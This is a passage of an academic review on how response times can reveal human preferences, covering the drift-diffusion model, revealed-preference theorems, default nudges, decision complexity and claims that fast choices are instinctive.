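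Most of the systematic mistakes involved caution. When students had been told to be accurate, teams using the DDM usually detected the higher boundary, but they often also reported a longer non-decision time. Teams using the rival linear ballistic accumulator, in which evidence for each option accumulates separately and without moment-to-moment noise, tended to report that the task had become easier. Ease corresponds to drift, so in a study of preferences this mistake would make a more careful person look like one with stronger preferences. Leaving out the answers about non-decision time, seven of the ten DDM analyses were right more than 80 per cent of the time, and the best reached 93 per cent. Dutilh and colleagues thought of this comparison only after seeing the results.

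Some of these apparent mistakes may have been correct. Students told to be accurate may have concentrated harder, which would raise the drift rate, or checked the key before pressing it, which would lengthen non-decision time. Dutilh and colleagues rescored the answers under each assumption. The first assumption favours the accumulator model and the second favours the DDM. An experimenter controls the instructions but not everything people do in response, so the right answers are not certain even in this study.

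The results support using the DDM to separate ease from caution in quick perceptual judgments. Extending them to preferences requires a further inference, because experimenters cannot set how much someone likes a snack as precisely as they can set the share of dots that move together.

### Where the model fails

Hellmann and Pachur (2026), in *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, fitted the DDM to 14 existing data sets on gambles, with 1,388 people and 199,157 choices. They let drift depend on the gambles' values according to cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. The DDM implies that stronger preferences produce faster choices, but the strength of this pattern varied considerably across the data sets. The model fitted response times poorly when people accepted or rejected a single gamble and when they chose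 between two simple ones. It did reasonably well when both gambles had more than one possible prize. The model therefore tends to fit badly for gambles like Konovalov and Krajbich's first one, which people could take or refuse.

The estimated preferences were much less sensitive. Hellmann and Pachur compared them with estimates from a model that ignored response times, and agreement between the two ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even though the DDM described the times badly in some of the data sets. This is reassuring for anyone measuring attitudes to risk, though it also suggests that the preference estimates came mostly from the choices. Estimates of caution can't be checked in the same way, because choices alone do not identify the boundary. Where the model describes response times badly, there is therefore little reason to trust its measure of how much evidence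 a person demanded.

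## Can response times reveal a preference when nothing is known about the noise?

The drift-diffusion model (DDM) recovers preferences from response times by assuming a particular kind of noise, and Hellmann and Pachur found that it describes response times badly for some kinds of choice. Other researchers have asked what response times can show when the form of the noise is unknown. They start from a *random utility model*, in which each option's utility on a given occasion is a fixed value plus a random term, and the person chooses the option with the higher total. The fixed values represent the person's preferences, and the random terms represent whatever makes choices vary from one occasion to the next, such as a passing mood or a misreading of the options.

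### The same choices from opposite preferences

Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between x and y. On 60 per cent of occasions x seems better by 1 unit of utility, and on the other 40 per cent y seems better by 2. The person chooses x 60 per cent of the time, but the average difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so y has the higher average utility. If y's advantage were 1 instead of 2, the person would make the same choices, but the average difference would be +0.2 and x would have the higher average utility.

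*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) proves that if a person sometimes takes each option, choice frequencies alone can't reveal which one they prefer on average. For example, a person might choose x on 60 per cent of occasions and y on 40 per cent. If y's advantage on its occasions is spread evenly between 0 and 1, they add −0.2 to the average value of x minus y. If x's advantage on its occasions is spread evenly between 0 and some maximum m, they add 0.3m. The average is then 0.3m − 0.2, which can be zero or any positive number, depending on m. Widening y's range instead can make it any negative number. The result holds even though the observer knows that the person always takes the option that seems better at the time, which is much more than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows.

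Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that the noise is symmetric, as logistic regression does. Under that assumption, the option a person chooses more than half the time always has the higher average utility. But asymmetric noise can arise in ordinary ways. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of a choice between a certain payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. The person values an amount m at m^α, where α measures tolerance for risk and varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 across occasions. The gamble is worth 20^(α−1) and the certain payment is worth 1, so the person takes the certain payment whenever α is below 1, which is 60 per cent of the time. But the certain payment is never ahead by more than 0.83, while the gamble can be ahead by as much as 2.31. The gamble is ahead by about 0.05 on average, so an analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude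 that the certain payment has the higher average utility.

This result depends on the unit of utility. The example fixes the certain payment's utility at 1 on every occasion. Fixing the gamble's utility at 1 instead would represent the same preferences at every α, but the certain payment's utility would then be higher by about 0.91 on average. When tastes themselves fluctuate, the average difference in utility means little unless the strength of a preference can be compared across occasions.

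### Adding the time of each choice

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues make this comparison with a *chronometric function*, which gives the response time for each size of utility difference. They assume that this function is decreasing, meaning that people choose faster the further apart the options seem. Psychologists have found this pattern when people judge which of two numbers is larger and when they pick a favourite colour. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) cites evidence of the pattern outside the laboratory, such as journal editors taking longer over papers of borderline quality.

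Response time here depends on the difference the person perceives at the moment of choice, including noise. Suppose that in the first example the response time is 2 seconds divided by this difference. Choices of x then take 2 seconds and choices of y take 1 second. If y's advantage were only 1, all choices would take 2 seconds. The two cases now produce different data, and the fast choices of y indicate that y's advantage is large when it has one.

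Let p be the share of choices that go to x, F_x(t) the share of the x choices that the person makes by time t, and F_y(t) the same for y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 1, that the data reveal a preference for x over y if

F_y(t) ≤ (p/(1 − p)) · F_x(t) at every time t.

The data reveal a preference for x over y if x has at least as high a fixed value as y in every random utility model that fits the data and has a decreasing chronometric function. If the inequality is strict at some time, the preference is strict too. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p simplifies the condition, which then requires that the person has chosen x at least as often as y by every deadline.

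The proof turns deadlines into utility differences. The choices made by a given time are those in which the perceived difference was at least some size s. If x is level or ahead at every deadline, then for every s, x is at least as likely as y to be ahead by more than s. The average difference is

∫₀^∞ [P(x ahead by more than s) − P(y ahead by more than s)] ds,

which cannot be negative if the bracket never is. The observer doesn't need to know which s belongs to which time, as long as the same chronometric function applies to both options.

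In the example, p/(1 − p) is 1.5. By 1.5 seconds the person has made all the y choices and none of the x choices, so F_y is 1, F_x is 0, and the inequality fails. The data therefore reveal no preference for x, which is correct, because y is better. But they reveal no preference for y either, because by two seconds x is ahead by 60 choices to 40. The observer can tell that y's advantages are larger than x's, but not how much larger. If the one-second choices reflected a difference of 1.2 instead of 2, the average would be 0.6 − 0.48 = +0.12 and x would be better.

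Choices of y may be somewhat faster than choices of x without breaking the condition. Suppose a person chooses x 60 times and y 40 times. Within one second, they make 20 of the x choices and 15 of the y choices, and within two seconds, 45 and 35. The y choices are then faster at first, with 38 per cent made within one second, against 33 per cent of the x choices. If x also has the higher count for every other time limit, the data still reveal a preference for x.

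At late deadlines the condition reduces to p ≥ 1/2, so Theorem 1 never reveals a preference for the option that the person chooses less often. It shows which majorities an observer can trust without knowing the shape of the noise. It can overturn a majority only indirectly. For example, suppose someone mostly chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. If the first two majorities meet the condition, x must have a higher fixed value than z, so the majority for z over x is misleading. Researchers have since used the theorem to test whether intransitive choices and some well-known anomalies in choices between gambles reflect real preferences.

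Given enough data, this cautious method still reveals the preference when the usual models are right. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the better option always meets the condition if the noise is symmetric, or if a DDM with no head start produced the data. Random variation in the recorded times doesn't change this, provided it is independent of the utility difference. Benkert and colleagues report that, in Clithero's snack data, slightly more than 60 per cent of the comparisons in which people's answers varied met the condition. The others may involve asymmetric noise, but people repeated each comparison only ten times, so some comparisons will fail by chance.

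A head start toward one option can make response times appear to reveal a preference that doesn't exist. Person C, from the previous section, preferred neither snack but had a head start toward the one on the left, so C chose it more often and more quickly. The left snack is therefore ahead at every deadline, and Theorem 1 wrongly implies that C strictly prefers it. The theorem assumes that the noise averages to zero, but C's bias always favours the same side. No test on this pair alone could detect the error, because Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that any choice frequencies and response times for a single pair fit some model of the kind they study.

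### Ranking options that nobody has compared

With a stronger assumption about the noise, an observer can also use response times to rank two options that a person has never chosen between. Suppose the person usually chooses z over x and usually chooses z over y. If z's average advantage over x is smaller than its average advantage over y, x must be better than y. A slow choice of z suggests a small advantage, as in Konovalov and Krajbich's work. But both choices and times vary from trial to trial, so the observer has to decide which time to compare.

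Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that, if the noise is symmetric, the percentile to use for comparing z's average advantage over different options is the (1 − p)/p percentile of the response times for choices of z, where p is the share of choices that go to z. When p is 75 per cent, for example, the fastest third of the choices of z take no longer than this time. Suppose z's average advantage is g. The perceived advantage is below 0 with probability 1 − p and, by symmetry, above 2g with the same probability. Larger perceived advantages produce faster choices, so those above 2g produce the fastest choices of z, which are a fraction (1 − p)/p of all choices of z. The percentile time is therefore the response time at a perceived advantage of 2g, so a longer time means a smaller average advantage.

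The table shows a constructed example with three options, x, y and w. The response time is again 2 seconds divided by the perceived difference. The noise is uniformly distributed, with a wider range for some pairs than for others.

| Option compared with z | Average advantage of z | Range of perceived advantage | Share choosing z | Median time for z (seconds) | Percentile time for z (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
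| x | 1.0 | −1 to 3 | 75% | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| y | 0.8 | −0.2 to 1.8 | 90% | 2.22 | 1.25 |
| w | 0.6 | −2.4 to 3.6 | 60% | 1.11 | 1.67 |

The person likes w best of the three, then y, then x. Choice shares rank x above y, because the person chooses z over x less often than z over y. Median times rank w last, because the person is fastest when choosing z over w. Only the percentile times give the right order.

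If the noise has the same symmetric shape for every pair, as standard logistic regression assumes, choice shares are enough to rank x and y. The observer can then use response times to predict how often the person would choose x over y. Suppose the person usually chooses x over z and y over z, but chooses x over z more often. The observer finds the time by which the person has chosen y in half of all comparisons between y and z. If the person has chosen x in 73 per cent of all comparisons between x and z by that time, they should choose x over y 73 per cent of the time.

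| Conclusion | Assumption about the noise | Assumption about response times |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two options is better, from choices alone | Symmetric | None |
| Which of two options is better, by Theorem 1 | Averages to zero | Shorter for larger differences, in the same way for both options |
| Ranking of an unobserved pair, by the percentile rule | Symmetric | Shorter for larger differences, in the same way for both observed pairs |
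| Exact choice share for an unobserved pair | Symmetric, with the same shape for every pair | As for the percentile rule |

The journal version, *Time Will Tell* (2021), adds an empirical application and reports "remarkable prediction accuracy". Requiring both pairs to share a chronometric function is demanding, because one pair may be harder to compare for reasons unrelated to how close the options are. Benkert and colleagues relaxed this requirement and found that predictions for Clithero's data were more accurate when they were more robust to differences between the pairs.

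### Which conclusions survive a different chronometric function?

Benkert and colleagues derive several of these results from one general theorem. Choices alone determine only how much of the distribution of perceived differences lies below zero. If the observer also knew the chronometric function exactly, response times would reveal the whole distribution. The theorem covers the cases between these two.

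The method begins with any convenient chronometric function c*, such as the 2-seconds-divided-by-the-difference rule. The observer uses it to convert every response time into a utility difference, positive if the person chose x and negative if the person chose y. This gives a candidate distribution H, where H(v) is the share of differences that are no greater than v:

- for v ≤ 0, H(v) is the share of all decisions that ended in y by time c*(v)
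- for v > 0, H(v) is 1 minus the share of all decisions that ended in x by time c*(v)

If c* is the true function, H is the true distribution. A different function would assign different utility differences to the same response times, stretching or compressing the scale but keeping the differences in the same order. If the true function is instead c*(ψ(v)), with ψ increasing, the true distribution is H(ψ(v)). The theorem is that the data establish a property of the true distribution if H has that property and every admissible ψ preserves it.

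In the first example, c* gives differences of +1 and −2, with an average of −0.2. Another admissible function turns the −2 into −1.2, which makes the average positive, so the observer can't infer the sign of the average. The largest differences still favour y, provided the stretching is the same on both sides of zero. If x and y may have different chronometric functions, the observer can't conclude even this and can rely only on the 60–40 split.

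Theorem 1 is a special case. It requires that x be at least as likely as y to be ahead by any given amount, and this still holds after any stretching that treats the two options alike. The percentile rule compares the medians of two distributions. Any stretching that is the same for both pairs preserves the order of the medians, and with symmetric noise the median equals the average.

Benkert and colleagues tested the idea that slow choices are close ones, using answers from 1,200 people to the trolley problem, in which one can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing the death of one. In their data, 43.3 per cent thought it morally admissible to push a man onto the tracks, while 83.6 per cent accepted pulling a lever that diverts the trolley toward one person. They reasoned that people who were slow to reject pushing were close to accepting it, so a group with more of these people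 should shift more when the question changes to the lever. They compared nine pairs of groups, such as women and men or liberals and conservatives. The method made predictions for eight of the pairs, and all were correct. Response times may not fully explain this success, because the group predicted to shift more must also have at least as many people who rejected pushing, and so at least as many who could change their answer.

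### Choosing a default

A head start made Theorem 1 give the wrong answer about person C, and a default option can bias choices in much the same way. Policymakers use defaults as *nudges*, changes in presentation that influence people without restricting their options. If more people save for retirement when saving is the default, it isn't obvious whether the default helps them do what they want or pushes them away from it. Benkert and colleagues show how response times could settle this, given data from two opposite defaults.

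They illustrate the method with an experiment that Marta Serra-Garcia and Nora Szech ran during the COVID-19 pandemic. About 600 people recruited online said whether they intended to get vaccinated. For one group, the preset answer was an existing appointment, and people had to opt out of it. For another, the preset answer was no appointment, and people had to opt in. A third group chose with nothing preset, which provides a neutral frame for checking the method.

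The key assumption is that the two defaults distort choices symmetrically. Someone who is truly indifferent would perceive a small advantage for vaccination when it is the default, and an equal advantage for remaining unvaccinated when that is the default. They would also accept both defaults equally fast. The size of the distortion need not be known. Accepting a default may be faster because it takes fewer clicks, but the time saved must be the same for both defaults.

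Let t* be the time the indifferent person takes. In the opt-in group, people who truly prefer to remain unvaccinated accept the default before t*, and those who accept it only because it is the default do so later. The same holds for vaccination in the opt-out group. Since everyone truly prefers one or the other, t* is the time at which

share choosing no vaccine by t* under opt-in + share choosing the vaccine by t* under opt-out = 1.

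The first term is then the share of people who truly prefer to remain unvaccinated.

In the experiment, 34.2 per cent chose to remain unvaccinated under opt-in and 30.3 per cent under opt-out. The shares that followed the default were therefore 34.2 per cent under opt-in and 69.7 per cent under opt-out, which add up to 103.9 per cent. Benkert and colleagues first adjusted each response time for how long the person took over the rest of the study, to allow for people who are slow at everything. The method then removes the slowest of the choices that followed the default until the two shares add up to 100 per cent. Most of these slow choices were vaccine choices under opt-out, so removing them lowered that share by 3.5 points and the opt-in share by only 0.4. The resulting estimate is that 33.8 per cent truly prefer no vaccine.

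Benkert and colleagues compared this with two methods that don't use response times. One averages the two observed shares. The other, by Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck, counts only people who chose against the default, on the grounds that their choices must reflect what they want.

| Method | Estimated share preferring no vaccine |
|---|---|
| Response times | 33.8% |
| Average of the two defaults | 32.3% |
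| Goldin and Reck | 31.5% |
| Observed with no default | 33.5% |

The methods also disagree about which default is better. The result with no default implies that about 82 per cent of the people swayed by the default would rather remain unvaccinated, so opt-in matches the wishes of more of them. The response-time estimate also favours opt-in, while Goldin and Reck's method favours opt-out and averaging always gives a tie. This comparison counts only what people want for themselves and leaves out the benefit of vaccination to others.

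Benkert and colleagues also drew 5,000 random resamples of the opt-in and opt-out groups. The response-time estimate was closest to the 33.5 per cent benchmark in 56.7 per cent of them, compared with 22.5 per cent for Goldin and Reck's method and 20.8 per cent for averaging. In 2,743 resamples, the benchmark lay between the two groups' percentages, so one default was clearly better for the people it swayed. The response-time method identified the better default in 65.8 per cent of these resamples, and Goldin and Reck's method did so in 33.8 per cent.

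Benkert and colleagues call their prediction strikingly accurate, but the sample is too small to support this. If the three groups were of equal size, each had about 200 people, so one person changes a group's result by half a percentage point. The estimate then depends on removing about eight slow answers. The benchmark has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so chance could easily explain the differences between it and all three estimates. Even the 3.9-point difference between the two defaults could be due to chance. Resampling doesn't solve this, because it keeps the benchmark fixed and reuses the same 400 or so answers. The experiment shows that the method can be applied to real data, but a convincing test would need a larger sample and a default with a stronger effect.

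### Errors that do not average out

Theorem 1 requires no knowledge of the shape of the noise, but it assumes that the noise averages to zero. If someone's errors tend in one direction, the average perceived difference is the true difference plus the average error. Choices and response times depend only on the perceived difference. An average perceived difference of 0.2 in favour of x could therefore come from a true preference for x of 0.2 with errors that average to zero, or from a true preference for y of 0.3 with an average error of 0.5 in favour of x. Both produce the same choices at the same speeds, so more data cannot distinguish them.

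Köszegi and Rabin's imaginary investor Fiona makes an error of this kind. After six heads in a row she believes tails is more likely, so the gamble that pays more on tails seems better to her by 0.023 units of utility. At fair odds, the other gamble is better by 0.008 under her own utility function. If she also made small, symmetric random errors, she would choose the wrong gamble more often than not, and it would be ahead at every deadline. Theorem 1 would then imply that she prefers the wrong gamble.

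The nudging method could correct Fiona's error, because after six tails she makes the opposite one. The better gamble then seems to her better by 0.039, and averaging the two cases gives its true advantage of 0.008. But an observer would have to know that the two errors are equal and opposite, and cannot learn this from choices and response times. If Fiona overestimated the chance of tails by the same amount whatever had come before, there would be no opposite case to compare, and an observer applying Theorem 1 would mistake her miscalculation for a preference.

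## When does a slow choice mean a hard problem and not near-indifference?

Person B, from the comparison of drift and caution, chose the better snack 73 per cent of the time. Together with B's response times, this implied a drift rate of 0.25 and a boundary of 2. But that drift rate is the product of the utility difference between the snacks and B's processing efficiency, k.

Two different people could therefore have produced B's record. Person D has a utility difference of 0.5 and an efficiency of 0.5, so D cares which snack it is but finds the two hard to compare. Person E has a utility difference of 0.25 and an efficiency of 1, so E compares them easily but finds little difference between them. If both have a boundary of 2, their choice probabilities and distributions of response times are identical, so more observations of the same pair would not tell them apart. But D loses twice as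 much utility as E from each wrong choice, and only D has much to gain from a clearer label.

### What would separate the two

One remedy is to watch each person choose between many pairs that share the same efficiency. If D's drift rate is 0.25 for one pair and 0.5 for another, the second utility difference is twice the first, whatever k is. This lets the observer compare the strength of one person's preferences across pairs, but it does not fix the scale, so the observer still cannot say whether D or E cares more.

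A pair of options with a known utility difference would fix the scale. Pairs that differ only by a sum of money are the obvious candidates, but people compare them unusually easily, so we can learn little from them about how efficiently people compare other pairs.

Another remedy is to show the same pair more simply. If a simpler layout raises D's efficiency from 0.5 to 1, D's drift rate doubles to 0.5, and D chooses faster and more accurately. If E was already comparing the snacks as efficiently as anyone can, E's speed and accuracy stay the same. The remedy works only if the new layout brings both people to the same efficiency. If it doubled efficiency for both, their speed and accuracy would improve together and still match.

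Benkert and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that the psychologist Amos Tversky discussed in 1972. Someone choosing between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar chooses quickly and nearly always the same way, although only a dollar is at stake. Choosing between Paris and Rome is slower and less consistent, even for someone who would pay $200 to go to one rather than the other. An observer who took speed as a measure of how strong a preference is would conclude that the dollar matters more than the city. The efficiency differs between the pairs because one option in the first pair contains everything in the other, so the person only has to notice the extra dollar.

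### When people give up on hard problems

Although a hard problem can slow choices down, Gonçalves (2024) shows in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (revised May 2026) that it can also speed them up. In the model, a person chooses between two options without knowing which is better, and at first thinks each is equally likely to be better. Evidence arrives as in the DDM. The complexity of the problem, κ, is the ratio of noise to signal in that evidence, so with noise fixed at one unit, κ is 1 divided by the drift rate. Each second of thought reduces the person's payoff by c. The person knows κ before starting and stops when more thought would no longer raise the expected payoff.

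The best rule is to stop at a fixed level of certainty. Suppose the right choice is better than the wrong one by G, whichever option it is, and let x be the log-odds of being right at the moment of stopping. Gonçalves's conditions then reduce to

e^x − e^(−x) + 2x = 2G/(cκ²).

The left side rises with x, so a more complex problem lowers the certainty at which it is best to stop. The mean time is

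(κ²/2) · x · tanh(x/2).

Greater complexity raises κ², because each gain in certainty takes longer, but it also lowers x, because the person settles for less certainty. The first effect is stronger in easy problems, and the second is stronger in very complex ones.

The table shows the results of these formulas for someone to whom saving a second of thought is worth a tenth as much as making the right choice. For comparison, it also shows results for someone who uses the same boundary for every problem, the one that is best at a drift rate of 1.

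| Drift rate | Chooses correctly, adjusting to complexity | Mean time (seconds) | Chooses correctly, fixed boundary | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 0.52 | 99.5% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 94% | 1.17 | 94% | 1.17 |
| 0.7 | 86% | 1.36 | 87% | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.15 | 79% | 1.58 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 0.38 | 66% | 1.74 |

With a fixed boundary, a slower choice always means a harder problem. Gonçalves proves this for a broad class of stopping rules that don't depend on complexity, including many in which the person requires less evidence as time passes. The result can fail if the rule treats the two options differently and tightens abruptly. The person who adjusts the boundary to the problem's complexity is fastest on the hardest problem in the table, where the choice is little better than a guess.

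If the observer knows the right answer, accuracy can be used to tell a quick guess from a quick solution. Otherwise, repeated choices can help, since guesses vary, but a consistent choice doesn't always reflect a strong preference. Gonçalves's model also covers choices in which one kind of mistake is worse than the other. For example, someone offered a new pension plan may stand to lose more from a bad switch than to gain from a good one. If the plans are complex enough, this person immediately keeps the old plan every time, without comparing them, so the choice is as fast and consistent as one based on a strong preference.

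The same reasoning complicates comparisons between people. In an extension of the model, Gonçalves lets people choose how hard they work, and effort is easier for more able people. This has the same effect as giving the more able person a higher drift rate. If that rate is twice as high, the more able person takes 0.52 seconds on an easy problem (drift rates of 2 and 1), and the other takes 1.17. On a hard problem (drift rates of 0.5 and 0.25), the more able person takes 1.15 seconds, and the other gives up after 0.38. So a student who hands in an exam early may have finished it or given up.

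### Do people adjust in this way?

The meaning of a slow choice depends partly on what makes the choice difficult. People have to compare two options to learn that they are nearly equal, but they can see a long list of fees from the start. Gonçalves therefore expects people to slow down as the options get closer in value, but to slow down and then speed up as visible complexity increases.

Gonçalves and two co-authors tested this by asking people which of two sums was larger. When the totals were closer together, people were slower and less accurate. When each sum had more terms, people were again less accurate, but their response times did not consistently rise or fall. According to Gonçalves, experiments by Agranov, Schotter and Trevino (2026) also found no consistent relation between time and difficulty in lottery choices, auctions and several other tasks.

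Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer (2018) observed stopping rules directly in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes*. Their participants watched a canoe drift left and right on a screen and guessed which of two flags it would finally reach. The canoe's position contained all the useful evidence, so its position when someone answered showed how much evidence that person had required. Participants had one minute per block to earn as much as they could, and a cue showed whether the next trial would be easy or hard. Hard trials also paid less, so the best strategy was to answer them on much weaker evidence, but several participants never learned to do this.

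In a second experiment, the researchers removed the cue, so the best strategy was a single boundary that fell over time. Participants instead seem to have watched the canoe for a while to judge how hard each trial was, then set their boundary accordingly. People seem to adjust to difficulty, though often badly, so an observer can't assume that either column of the table applies.

There is also evidence that people don't give up quickly on hard problems. *Choosing Complexity* (2026) describes an experiment by the economist Ryan Oprea in which people followed rules for typing sequences of letters. Oprea doubted that lack of effort explained the errors, because people often failed far into the task and spent longer on failed tasks than on successful ones. But giving up is much more tempting in the choices that the DDM describes, because a guess between two options is right half the time, whereas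 a guess at a long sequence is almost never right.

### Adding a small bonus

If response time is an unreliable guide to complexity, researchers need another measure. When a task has a right answer, they can count mistakes. But *A robust measure of complexity* (2025) warns that effort depends on the reward, so one task may have more errors than another at low pay and fewer at high pay. It therefore ranks one task as more complex only if people do worse on it at every level of reward. Researchers cannot count mistakes in choices between snacks or holidays, because only the chooser knows the right answer.

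Gonçalves proposes paying a small bonus for one of the options and measuring how far choices shift toward it. The bonus lowers the certainty a person needs to take that option and raises the certainty needed for the other. People end up nearly certain in an easy problem anyway, so the bonus hardly matters there, but in a complex one they stop while still in doubt, and a small bonus can change their choice. For the person in the table who adjusts, a bonus worth a tenth of G would shift choices by 0.2 percentage points at a drift rate of 2, by 7 points at 0.5 and by 32 points at 0.25. The effect keeps growing with complexity, even where response times have begun to fall.

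The experiment with sums fits this prediction. As the number of terms grew, choices responded more strongly to the bonus. When the totals moved closer together, there was no significant response. This at first seems to be the test we need, because it distinguishes complex problems from close ones.

It doesn't carry over so easily to preferences. In a task with sums, a right answer can earn the same prize however close the totals are. When two snacks are close in value, choosing the wrong one also loses less, so a given bonus is larger relative to the difference. Suppose D and E have each chosen the boundary of 2 because it is the best one for them, which in Gonçalves's model means that E loses half as much utility as D per unit of time. A bonus of 0.05 units of utility then shifts D's choices by about 8 points and E's by about 17. E has the weaker preference and responds more, although D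 faces the more complex problem.

The ordinary DDM with a fixed boundary gives the same ranking. If the bonus adds to the utility of the better snack, D's drift rate rises to 0.275 and E's to 0.3. D then chooses that snack 75 per cent of the time and E 77 per cent, up from 73 per cent for both.

A strong response to a bonus can therefore mean a complex problem or a weak preference. Gonçalves's theorem is consistent with this, because it compares problems with the same amount at stake. But when two people already match in choices and response times, their responses to a small bonus show the relative sizes of their utility differences. Under both models, a person with half the utility difference responds about twice as strongly. This holds only if an extra dollar is worth the same to both people and each takes the bonus fully into account.

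Gonçalves acknowledges other limits. People have to recognise, at least roughly, how complex the problem is, and in the sums experiment and others like it they learned to respond to the bonus only with practice. If people follow a fixed stopping rule that ignores the bonus, their choices do not respond to it at all. If the bonus shifts the rule but doesn't otherwise change it, we may learn nothing about complexity from the size of the response. Earlier experiments have also found that people react less to incentives than theory predicts, so a weak response is poor evidence that a problem is simple.

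### Learning that two options are close

In Gonçalves's model, the person knows how much is at stake and how informative the evidence will be. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) studies someone who must learn the size of the utility difference while deciding. The person starts by treating the utility of each option as a draw from a normal distribution. Noisy evidence about both options then arrives over time, and each second spent on it reduces the person's payoff by the same amount.

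If the evidence is evenly balanced after half a second, the person has learned little, and one option may still be much better than the other. If it is still balanced after ten seconds, the options are probably close, so the person would gain little by finding the better one and it makes sense to stop. The best boundary therefore shrinks toward zero, roughly in proportion to 1/t at late times.

A shrinking decision boundary makes slow choices less accurate. Slow choices are also less accurate because easy choices tend to finish early, so the slow ones are mostly hard. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that accuracy falls with decision time when an observer pools many decisions by a person whose initial beliefs are correct. For a single pair of options, accuracy doesn't always fall throughout, because the best boundary can rise for a while before it shrinks.

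This matches what experimenters usually see, and the approximately optimal boundary described more of the people in their data than a constant or exponentially falling boundary did. The fit is weaker evidence that people stop optimally than it may seem, because Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that almost any pattern of choices and times is consistent with optimal stopping if the cost of time can change freely during a decision.

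The model implies that slow mistakes should mostly be small, because people deliberate longest when the options are close in value. But the person choosing, like the outside observer, takes slow progress as a sign that the options are close, and this inference is right only if the person knows how informative the evidence is. Someone who underestimates the complexity of two mortgages could make slow progress, conclude that there is little difference between them and stop, and the resulting mistake might be expensive.

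### Are fast choices instinctive?

Some researchers instead interpret fast choices as signs of instinct. In 2007 the economist Ariel Rubinstein used response times to classify decisions as instinctive or cognitive, and others have used them to argue that people are instinctively generous or selfish. Many of these arguments rest on *dual-process theories*. As Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) describe them in *Rethinking fast and slow*, one kind of thinking starts automatically in response to a stimulus, while the other is deliberate and relies on working memory. If the automatic kind is faster, any quick choice may seem instinctive.

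Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016), in *Fairness is intuitive*, a commentary on a paper of that name, point out that a fast choice isn't necessarily intuitive, even though intuitive choices may be fast. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, show how inferring intuition from speed can produce almost any result. Two experimenters might want to know whether people instinctively favour ale or bourbon. One happens to offer fine ales and cheap bourbons, and finds that people choose ale faster. The other offers the reverse and finds that people choose bourbon faster, but both have measured only which drinks people found easy to choose.

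They found the same pattern in real data. In one experiment, 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous way of dividing money. Selfish choices took 2.82 seconds and generous ones 3.10, but this difference could arise without selfishness being instinctive. People chose the selfish option 64 per cent of the time, so the experiment contained more choices in which selfishness was clearly attractive. The more selfish a person's choices were, the slower their generous choices were relative to their selfish ones. When the researchers used each person's estimated utilities to compare choices in which the preference was equally strong, they found no significant difference in speed.

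Leaving out data created a difference in response times in a study of choices between $25 now and a larger sum later. In the full set, people chose the $25 on 53 per cent of trials, and immediate and delayed choices took about equally long. The researchers then kept only the 140 of 216 trials in which the immediate payment should look attractive to a typical person. In this subset, immediate choices were significantly faster, at 1.15 seconds against 1.26 for delayed choices.

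A third test varied the incentives. Each of 175 people, in groups of four, decided how much of 40 units of money to give to a common pool. Every unit given returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units to each group member.

| Return to each member | Average share given | Given by the faster half | Given by the slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

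The faster half gave more only when giving was cheap, though the difference in the middle row could be due to chance. If generosity were instinctive and speed revealed instinct, they should have given more in every row. Varying the return also helps separate preference from efficiency, because it changes how attractive giving is while the rules and the screen stay the same. Complexity is therefore an unlikely explanation for the reversal.

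Krajbich and colleagues allow that people may have instincts, and say their results leave room for a general bias toward generosity. A better test of instinct changes the conflict within a problem and keeps the rest as similar as possible. In *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016) took puzzles whose tempting answer is wrong and rewrote them so that the tempting answer was right. For puzzles from a standard test of reflection, people answered the rewritten versions faster, as dual-process theories predict. The inference depends on comparing the two versions, because a single fast answer would prove little.

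AlphaGalileo's *Complex decisions*, a press release on a 2026 study of chess by Uwe Sunde and colleagues, reports that faster decisions in complex positions tended to be better. Sunde suggests that a quick move may reflect a strong intuition about the position. The pattern would also arise if players moved quickly when they happened to find a position easy, the explanation Krajbich and colleagues would want to rule out first.

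### Other ways to tell the cases apart

*Baseline normalisation*, the adjustment for general slowness that Benkert and colleagues made in the vaccination study, can also use a single routine question, such as one about marital status. Suppose one person takes six seconds to choose a pension plan and two to state their marital status, while another takes three seconds and one. Dividing the first time by the second gives three for both people, so the first person is slower in general. Benkert and colleagues note that this method fails if one group finds the main question more confusing but answers the routine one as fast as the other group. D and E could differ in this way, since D may read and type as quickly as E but still struggle to compare snacks. A routine question would help more if it had the same form and complexity as the main question.

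Time pressure changes how much evidence people require before they choose. Varying it can reveal early stopping, because people who err by rushing should do better with more time, but it can't separate D from E, because their records would still match if a deadline lowered both boundaries equally.

Giving people more time is more useful for detecting surrender. The person in the table with a drift rate of 0.25 stops after 0.38 seconds and is right 58 per cent of the time. If they had to consider the evidence for nine seconds, they would be right 77 per cent of the time. Someone who answered quickly because the choice was easy would gain almost nothing from the extra time.

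Time pressure also changes what a slow answer means. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, cite experiments in which slow answers were less accurate than fast ones under normal conditions but more accurate when people were rewarded for speed. One explanation they offer is that people in a hurry stop at roughly random moments, so those who stop later have seen more evidence. If so, an observer would be wrong to take their slow answers as a sign that the options were nearly equal.

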